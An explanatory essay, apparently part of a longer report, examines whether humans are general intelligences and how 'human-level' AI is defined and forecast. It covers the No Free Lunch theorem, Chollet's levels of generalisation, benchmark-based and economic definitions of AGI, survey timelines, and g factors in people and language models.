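In February 2026, LeCun and three other researchers published a longer version of the case against calling humans general intelligences, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. The second is that people can specialise in any given task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then holds humans up as the model of it.

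They dispute the claim about ordinary adults by suggesting that we ask one to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Their example against the claim about specialising is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen shows how far a human can adapt to chess, but they say he is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better.

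Hassabis and Elon Musk had accused LeCun of mixing up two kinds of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues deny this and say that people have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but grant it for the sake of argument. They argue that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and that under these limits they can handle only a "tiny sliver" of all possible problems. They conclude that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

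This argument uses a stricter definition of general intelligence than that of Hassabis, who sets those limits aside. It therefore does not refute him, and the disagreement is about which definition is more useful.

The "tiny sliver" argument also proves too much. LeCun estimated the sliver's size in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an earlier interview. If the optic nerve from one eye has a million fibres, each either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible input patterns. A rule for recognising something assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. (LeCun mistakenly gave the first number for both.) With only three fibres, there would be 8 patterns and 256 rules. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized" because the visual cortex can compute only a minute share of these rules.

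Every other physical system has the same limitation. A memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so it can store at most 2ⁿ different rules. A computer with one bit for each atom in the observable universe, or about 10⁸⁰ bits, would still cover a negligible fraction of the total. By this standard everything is ridiculously specialised, so the count is no reason to single out humans.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

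David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997, for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for learning from examples. If every possible way of assigning answers to questions is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on questions that were not among the examples.

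To see why, suppose all eight strings of three bits are equally likely, and someone has to guess the last bit after seeing the first two. Two strings begin with 00, namely 000 and 001, so whatever a rule guesses after 00, it is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds after 01, 10 and 11. Each of the 16 possible rules is therefore right for four of the eight strings, which is no better than tossing a coin.

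The tie can disappear when some strings are more common than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each come up a quarter of the time, and the other six strings share the remaining half equally. A rule that predicts the third bit by repeating the second is right two-thirds of the time. If 010 and 101 are the common strings instead, the same rule is right one-third of the time.

| Rule for the last bit | All strings equally likely | 000 and 111 common | 010 and 101 common |
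|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Repeat the second bit | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Reverse the second bit | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

One rule can do better than another on average only if the last bit is to some extent predictable. An uneven distribution doesn't guarantee this. If most strings began with 00 but a fair coin still decided the last bit, every rule would again be right half the time. *No Free Lunch* results for learning require the opposite, that the answers already seen reveal nothing about the rest, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) calls this a very strong assumption.

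An even spread over all functions is a poor description of the tasks people care about. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that such a spread puts the vast majority of the weight on nearly random functions. Failing to find a pattern in these is not a human limitation, because there is no pattern to find. Chollet makes a similar point in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment and that the tasks that arise in it are not an even sample of all possible tasks.

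The theorem also implies that specialists do no better than generalists. When all eight strings are equally likely, a rule designed for one kind of string, a rule designed for several kinds and a coin flip all score one half. Since all agents perform equally well under the theorem, it can't show that humans are more specialised than some other agent.

LeCun is right that the theorem rules out a learner that beats chance on every possible problem. Hassabis agrees that success depends on a fit between the learner and its tasks, so they differ over how close the fit has to be. A learner that sees many strings from the same source and counts how each pair usually continues will eventually be right about two-thirds of the time in both uneven cases. It has to assume that the future will resemble the past, but it doesn't have to assume which strings are common. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal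 Induction* (2011) makes this argument for Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, which assumes that the environment has some structure without specifying what kind.

Goldfeder and colleagues also put the theorem in terms of energy. If an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, they argue, the share for each task approaches zero, so an agent that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. But a child who learns one method of addition can add infinitely many pairs of numbers. The wiki entry *General intelligence* gives another example, that driving a blue car takes almost exactly the same mental work as driving a red one.

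How much performance a system loses by being broad depends on how much its tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, but tasks can also compete for a neural network's capacity and make it worse at each. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction by concentrating on that problem alone. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines an intelligence with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored out of 100, whose power is the product of the three scores. If (10, 10, 10) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, the specialist is more powerful, by 2,500 to 1,000. If the same effort could produce (20, 20, 20), the generalist would be more powerful, with 8,000. The theorem doesn't determine which of these assumptions about effort is realistic.

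### Tasks that no human can learn

In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and machines can learn some tasks that no human can. In his view, humans and other animals have "limited domain generality", and the ranges of what they can learn only partly overlap. For example, people cannot learn the "languages" of animals, and animals cannot learn chess.

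Yampolskiy's examples of tasks beyond people include working out a face from a voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. AI systems had done all of these by 2020. However, Yampolskiy does not describe any attempt to train people to do them, and some tasks that look impossible can be learned. Most people struggle to remember a phone number, but Yampolskiy notes that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi with special techniques.

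For a firmer test, he proposes estimating how long a person would need to work through a learning task and checking whether 120 years would be enough. If a task required ten billion examples, a person studying one per second without sleeping would need more than 300 years, so they could not learn it by that method. They might still find a shortcut, as a person who understands multiplication does not need to memorise every product.

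LeCun's best example is a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and inserts a device that connects its million fibres to the brain in a fixed random order. All the information still arrives, but signals from adjacent points in the world reach distant parts of the visual cortex. Neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours, so they can't easily combine those signals. LeCun says that even someone who had the operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people.

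A fully connected neural network would have no such difficulty. Each unit in its first layer receives every input, and the network starts with no assumption about which inputs are neighbours, so it learns equally well from scrambled and unscrambled pictures. A network with local connections would struggle, as LeCun expects the brain to. Those connections help with ordinary pictures, because the network doesn't have to learn from scratch that nearby points tend to belong together.

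The scramble is therefore a plausible example of a task that a machine can learn and a human can't, and the structure of the brain would explain why. LeCun calls it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration", but it is still a thought experiment, and its conclusion depends on how far an infant's brain can reorganise itself, which can't be settled mathematically.

Yampolskiy's definition has a greater problem. If being general means being able to learn whatever any other agent can, no physical agent is general, because every physical agent has a finite memory and one with a larger memory could learn a longer list of random digits. Some tasks are even harder, such as reversing a secure hash function, which turns a string of characters into a code called a hash. *General intelligence* points out that no agent that fits inside the physical universe could recover the string from its hash unless it had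 the answer built in, like the agent with the code to the safe.

Yampolskiy suggests that an AI system could escape the No Free Lunch theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. For the three-bit strings, this would mean storing all 16 rules and picking one after seeing the first two bits. But any method of picking gives one guess for each opening pair, so it is itself one of the 16 rules and is right half the time. Having many algorithms helps only if something about the task indicates which one to use.

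### Chollet's ladder

Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree rather than choosing between "general" and "specialised", and Yampolskiy quotes his scale at length. At the lowest level, *local generalisation*, a system can handle new cases of a single familiar task, such as recognising cats in photographs it has not seen before. *Broad generalisation* covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot with this ability could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen. *Extreme generalisation* covers all the tasks and domains within human experience. Chollet calls this level "generality", but "only in a limited sense", because he defines it by reference to humans. The highest level, *universality*, would extend to any task that an agent could practically tackle in our universe. That is a smaller set than all possible tasks, which the No Free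 Lunch theorem covers.

Chollet places people at the level of extreme generalisation and gives examples of the limits of their abilities. People have trouble planning more than a few years ahead and can't think effectively in four or more dimensions. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a very simple method that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost identical mathematically, so the difference in performance suggests that people have a special aptitude for finding short routes rather than a general aptitude for route problems.

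Goldfeder and colleagues object that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms. But "general" is often a relative term. In *General intelligence*, it means much more widely applicable than chimpanzee intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also worked out the theory of relativity, which evolution can't have prepared them for. These achievements show that human learning extends well beyond the tasks that shaped the brain, though not that people can learn everything.

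On this scale, LeCun denies that people have universality, while most of Hassabis's examples show extreme generalisation, so both can be right. Hassabis goes beyond extreme generalisation only when he says that a brain could learn anything computable.

### Brains as Turing machines

A simple argument for that stronger claim is that a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the rules of any Turing machine one step at a time, and so can carry out any computation. But this assumes unlimited time. At one step per second, a person would complete about 3.8 billion steps in 120 years, which is about as many as a single core of a modern processor completes in a second or two.

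Someone could also deal with the scrambled optic nerve this way, by writing down the signals and working out by hand what they show. At one bit per second, reading one million-bit picture would take more than 11 days. In 120 years the person could read fewer than 3,800 pictures, or about six minutes of vision at ten pictures per second, and would have no time left to analyse them.

Carrying out a computation is also different from learning. The person with the pencil needs someone to supply the rules, whereas a learner has to find them. An ordinary laptop is as close to a Turing machine as a brain is, but nobody would call a laptop with no software a general intelligence. Hassabis mentions learning and data as well as time and memory, but the comparison with Turing machines supports only the claim that a brain could run a suitable learning program, not that it has one.

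### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends a different kind of universality, in which all people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) summarises his view as the claim that people differ in knowledge but not in intelligence. According to the notes for the Christian Transhumanist Association's interview *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, no alien or future AI could belong to a higher category of mind.

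Deutsch bases this on the theory of computation. A universal computer can imitate any physical process, given enough time and memory, and he says he proved this in the 1980s. Thinking is a physical process, and he argues that human minds are universal in the same way. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up the difference with tools. Deutsch concludes that people can understand any explanation that another being could understand.

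Many of the examples against human generality don't refute this view, because it is about understanding rather than performance. People can understand how a chess program works even though they can't beat it. LeCun can explain what the scrambled optic nerve would do to a person's vision, although he believes nobody could learn to see with it.

The limits of memory are a more serious difficulty. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all computers are equally capable because each could in principle run any program. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that a limit on quantity can become a limit on kind, because a person may never grasp a theory with more interdependent parts than they can hold in mind. Writing helps because people can divide a long proof into short steps and check each one, but they may still not understand the whole.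 The philosopher John Searle similarly argued in 1980 that a person could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.

Deutsch replies that people could augment their brains. This may be true, but it changes the claim to one about people with equipment that does not yet exist. The claim is also hard to test in unaugmented people. Only a few people do original research in quantum physics, which Yampolskiy takes as evidence that people differ in general ability. Deutsch can always answer that the others lacked the right knowledge or interest, and no experiment could give someone unlimited time to acquire them.

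### Three meanings of "can"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "can" in three ways. It may mean that a person could compute something in principle, with unlimited time and paper, that they could learn to do it in a lifetime, without machines, or that they are able to do it now.

| Task | Compute in principle | Learn in a lifetime | Do now (typical adult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess at club level | Yes | Yes, for many people | No |
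| Multiply 317 by 913 mentally | Yes | Yes, for many people | No |
| Beat the best chess programs | Yes, by running a better program by hand | No, as far as anyone knows | No |
| Recognise objects through a scrambled optic nerve | Yes, by analysing the signals on paper | No, if LeCun is right | No |
| Find a string that produces a given secure hash | Yes, by trying every string | No | No |

Hassabis's claim about Turing machines concerns what people can compute in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues are willing to grant this, and it applies equally to laptops, so there is little left to dispute. No one claims that a typical adult can do everything now, so an ordinary person's failure to compose like Beethoven is no objection to Hassabis or Deutsch.

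The remaining dispute is about what people can learn in a lifetime. Hassabis accepts that finite systems have to specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues call the human ability to adapt "incredible" within the range of tasks that people evolved to address. They still disagree about how much of importance lies outside that range. Humans will look general almost by definition if the comparison includes only tasks that people already do, but no agent will look general if it gives every possible task equal weight.

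A more informative comparison would use tasks that people value but only machines can learn, such as detecting signs of smoking in a retina. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim at tasks with "utility" both inside and outside the human range, but they leave open how to measure utility. Without such a measure, even a complete list of tasks humans can't learn would not settle how general humans are. The answer would also depend on whether humans get credit for building machines that can learn those tasks.

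## What does "human-level" mean, and which humans set the bar?

An examiner can test whether a machine performs as well as people do, however general or specialised people are. The examiner must first decide which people to compare it with, which tasks count, what tools each side may use, and how many of the tasks the machine must pass. Definitions of human-level AI differ on all four points, and most leave at least one open.

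Suppose a program takes 100 tests alongside a large group of people with the relevant skills. It beats 95% of them on 70 tests, 60% of them on another 20, and 30% of them on the last 10. Whether it has reached human level depends on the standard:

| People the program has to match | On more than half of the tests | On 90% of the tests | On every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median skilled person | Yes | Yes | No |
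| Top 10% | Yes | No | No |
| Top 1% | No | No | No |

If the last ten tests involve physical work and the examiner counts only mental work, the program beats the median person on every remaining test. The result also depends on the person's tools, because an accountant with a spreadsheet is harder to beat than one with a pencil.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade AI systems by how well they perform and how widely. The group worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg, who had helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". Above the lowest level, the grades are percentiles of adults who have the skill in question:

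| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
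| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Leaving out people who lack a skill sets a much higher bar for rare abilities. Suppose one adult in a hundred can translate from Japanese and the rest can't do it at all. The median translator is better than 99.5% of all adults. A program that matches this translator is rated only Competent, but it would be rated Virtuoso if the comparison included all adults.

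Genewein and colleagues blur this difference when they define AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equate it with Competent AGI. The median human can't translate Japanese, draft a contract or read an X-ray. A Competent AGI would do most such tasks as well as the median professional in each field, which no single person can do.

Morris and colleagues are less definite about the tasks and do not list them. They include only non-physical tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and they want tasks that people value whether or not anyone pays for them. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, suggesting that it depends on the task. For example, a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

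The share of tasks a system must pass is also unsettled. Morris and colleagues expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people fail at some tasks too. But they also write that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Taken literally, this sets the share at 100%. Their practical solution is a benchmark that testers keep extending. Once a system passes most of it, including the newly added tests, any failures nobody has found are probably too obscure to matter.

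Even with percentiles, the reference group is easy to forget. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but by their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw. A system's level can also depend on who operates it. Morris and colleagues noted that many users got only Competent results from DALL-E 2 because good instructions were hard to write.

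In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that such models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if a model's code or mathematics is unreliable.

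### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a "well-educated adult" in both the range and the quality of their mental abilities. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper uses ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and an AGI needs all 100 points.

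| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread takes to bake | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
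| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores apply to models from 2023 and 2025, not to the systems of late 2026. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the scores, they thought 100 was unlikely within a year. The barriers they listed included problems with abstract reasoning, intuitive physics and spatial memory, as well as invented facts and the inability to keep learning.

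The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastery of every ability in the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out is not the same as having a university degree. But the standard is lower than that of Morris and colleagues in one respect, because it excludes specialised professional knowledge. A system could score 100 and, like most educated adults, be unable to practise law. Another system could work as well as the median lawyer, accountant and programmer but rely on written notes because it remembered nothing from one day to the next. Morris and colleagues might count it as a Competent AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it an AGI.

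Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that compensate for a model's weaknesses. For example, developers load whole collections of documents into a model's working memory because it can't store them permanently, or connect it to a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. Loading documents this way is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. An employer may not care how a system remembers a client's name. The method matters more to someone who wants to know which abilities the system has, although people rely on notes and search engines too.

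Morris and colleagues warned that many psychological tests may be unsuitable for computers. For example, a model that lists forty uses for a pencil may have been trained on many such lists. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that an examiner can reword a question that may have been in the training data. But grading then requires judgement, and two examiners may give the same model different scores.

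The total also depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. If the first three abilities in the table counted for half of the total, GPT-5 would score 68 instead of 57. If long-term memory storage alone counted for 30%, it would score 44. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing all ten scores, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

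### Jobs and money

OpenAI's charter sets the bar by performance on most economically valuable work, rather than by a list of mental abilities. Morris and colleagues like the focus on results and agree that economic value is a possible measure, but they object that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no clear market value. They would also count what a system can do rather than what people already use it for, because laws or customs may keep it out of jobs it could do.

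"Most" also has several meanings. Suppose an AI system outperforms people in occupations that account for 60% of workers but only 40% of wages. It outperforms people at most work as measured by number of workers, but at less than half as measured by wages.

Some economic definitions don't compare AI with human workers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies can also make a lot of money, as the iPhone has. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues approve of using a long, complicated task that people value as a test, but worry that a system rewarded only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways. A program that was good only at trading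 might also pass.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a milestone for a single occupation. An "Automated Coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This compares whole workforces, and the AI can meet the bar even if losing the engineers would reduce output. Suppose the company produces 100 units of software with both, 40 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. It would keep the AI, although losing the engineers would cut its output by 60%.

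The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most precise occupational definition. In each mainly non-physical occupation, an AGI must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful, non-physical tasks. The comparison uses professionals' performance in 2025, so people who improve with newer AI tools do not raise the bar. The system must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

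The word "every" makes this standard very demanding. A system that passed 99% of the tasks in all other occupations but only 85% of a tax lawyer's would not be an AGI. The definition is also not entirely consistent within the article. A footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher human standard and a vaguer share of tasks.

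### Is human-level performance a formal property?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" is only a "sociological comparison" and cannot define AGI. People differ in culture, education and access to tools. There is no standard set of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine their abilities and no fixed limit on the resources they may use. Like LeCun, Majumdar holds that people are not general, since even their understanding of everyday language depends partly on patterns they already know.

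Majumdar proposes that a system can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives the weight of each task, a performance measure Π and a budget B. The budget covers computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. For a system A, average performance over tasks τ is

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ.

A stricter measure is the highest score that the system reaches on all but a fraction δ of the tasks.

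This framework can also make "human-level" precise. Let Π be the share of a stated group of people that the system outperforms, and give the 100 tests in the opening example equal weight. The program's score on the stricter measure is 0.95 if it may fall short on 30% of the tests, 0.60 if on 10%, and 0.30 if on 5%. "At least as good as the median skilled person on 90% of these tests" is therefore an exact property, and the program has it. Majumdar is right that "human-level" by itself names no formal property, but it does name one once someone has specified the people, tasks, tools and share.

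The argument that people are not general is a good reason not to treat "human-level" as another word for "general", but people can serve as a standard of comparison even if they aren't general.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How much this matters depends on what counts as small. If the pass mark is 90% of tasks and a system passes 97%, replacing one task in a hundred can lower its pass rate by at most one percentage point, so it still passes. Only a system close to the pass mark could fail because of such a change. Slightly changing every task, for instance by rewording the questions, could lower the pass rate far more if the system had learned to recognise particular wordings. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for this.

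A further theorem is that no computable procedure can identify every AGI without making a mistake. This rules out perfect certification, but examiners can still gather evidence, as they do when they test people.

### How the wording moves the date

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its definition of AGI to a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, and to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It asked both groups how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, in which year. The median probability was 80% in both groups, and the median year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

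Both years assume that AGI arrives this century. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives an overall probability of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This estimate is approximate because it combines median answers to different questions.

Shane Legg's dates are much earlier, but they are for an easier milestone, minimal AGI. In December 2025 he put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

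Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg would require it to pass tests of all such tasks, then give teams full access and several months to look for weaknesses. This standard covers a very high share of fairly ordinary tasks, so a system could pass without drafting contracts as well as the top tenth of lawyers, which the institute's definition requires. Legg calls a system "full AGI" only if it can also match exceptional human achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In the December 2025 interview, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

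Demis Hassabis means something closer to full AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, contrasts this with the January 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. Almost all humans would fail Hassabis's test, so a system could meet Amodei's standard without passing it.

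Hassabis's estimate of the time until AGI shortened during 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he estimated three to five years, and in October two to three. On 3 December, after moving from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind, he said at MIT that AGI might be only a few years away. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), reports that he still sees two gaps in current systems, which make mistakes on basic questions and can't come up with hypotheses as original as Riemann's.

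Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, seem to agree on a date of about 2028 for AGI because they use the word for different milestones. In December 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI in roughly two years, which puts full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033. Hassabis's October estimate for a milestone similar to full AGI is late 2028 to late 2029. On these figures his date is one to five years earlier than Legg's, though Legg may have brought his forward since.

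In an older survey, from 2023, AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two similar-sounding milestones. They expected "high-level machine intelligence", when machines outperform people at every task, by 2047, and "full automation of labor" by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment. However, the questionnaire, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked in both cases what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. A machine that was better than people at every task should also be able to do every job. Much of the gap may therefore come from respondents imagining different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

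Both dates had moved a long way in one year, from 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and from 2164 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

### Disagreement about progress

Forecasters can disagree even when a question is worded precisely. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This question leaves little room for interpretation, yet the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

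The same survey asked how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026. When it opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two.

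This fits a wider pattern described in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. This is a reason to treat the 2050 date with caution, although good short-term forecasts do not guarantee good long-term ones.

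Forecasters also change their answers to the same question. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals, since an average can change simply because different people answered. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both its first survey, in summer 2025, and its spring 2026 survey. Both times, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

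The definition of "human-level" also affects a forecast date far more when the forecaster expects slow progress. Suppose two milestones are 30 steps of improvement apart. Someone who expects ten steps a year will date them three years apart, while someone who expects one step every two years will date them 60 years apart. Legg expected only three to six years between matching ordinary people and matching the greatest human achievements, so for anyone who shares that view, the choice of definition changes the date very little.

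## Can humans and AI systems be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Forecasts of human-level AI usually treat intelligence as a quantity that rises as AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find this linear picture in the work of Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to become steadily less narrow, and of Nick Bostrom, who described a machine that would match one human and later all of humanity combined.

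Placing humans and AI systems on one scale of intelligence requires that, for any two systems, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. The idea of an "intelligence explosion" also requires measurable gaps between levels, because growth can't be called exponential without them. Capability profiles provide neither an overall ranking nor measurable gaps. A chess engine beats everyone at chess and fails at everything else, and it ranks below people on a single scale only because the scale gives more weight to breadth than to skill at one game.

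### The g factor in people

The best evidence that intelligence might be one quantity comes from testing people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked very different. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the *positive manifold*. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, caused it.

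Factor analysis turns this proposal into a model. Each test score is the sum of two parts, one due to g and one specific to that test, and the test's *loading* is a measure of how closely its scores are related to g. If g is all that the tests share, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The analyst has only the correlations and infers the loadings from them.

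A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the scores differ from person to person. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, this sum captures 46% of the variance, compared with 10% if they don't correlate at all. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people.

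The statistical pattern is very reliable. Different sets of tests yield versions of g that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts education, health and performance at work. But a single ability need not be the cause. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would also correlate if they drew on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose the mind had 100 independent abilities and each test used 50 of them, picked at random. Two tests would share about 25, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5 without any general ability. Another theory, mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow, as when reading builds the vocabulary that makes further reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain it.

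On any of these theories, g describes how people differ from one another, and it need not apply to other kinds of mind. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but a kangaroo's arm length would be a poor guide to its leg length. Similarly, someone who can multiply six-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other kinds of mathematics, but a pocket calculator is not. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such tests at best indicate a wider ability in humans, so a high score is little evidence of what else a machine can do.

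### A general factor among AI models

AI models could still have a g factor of their own. To look for one, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations. Among the 96 with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. All three figures are higher than usual for people.

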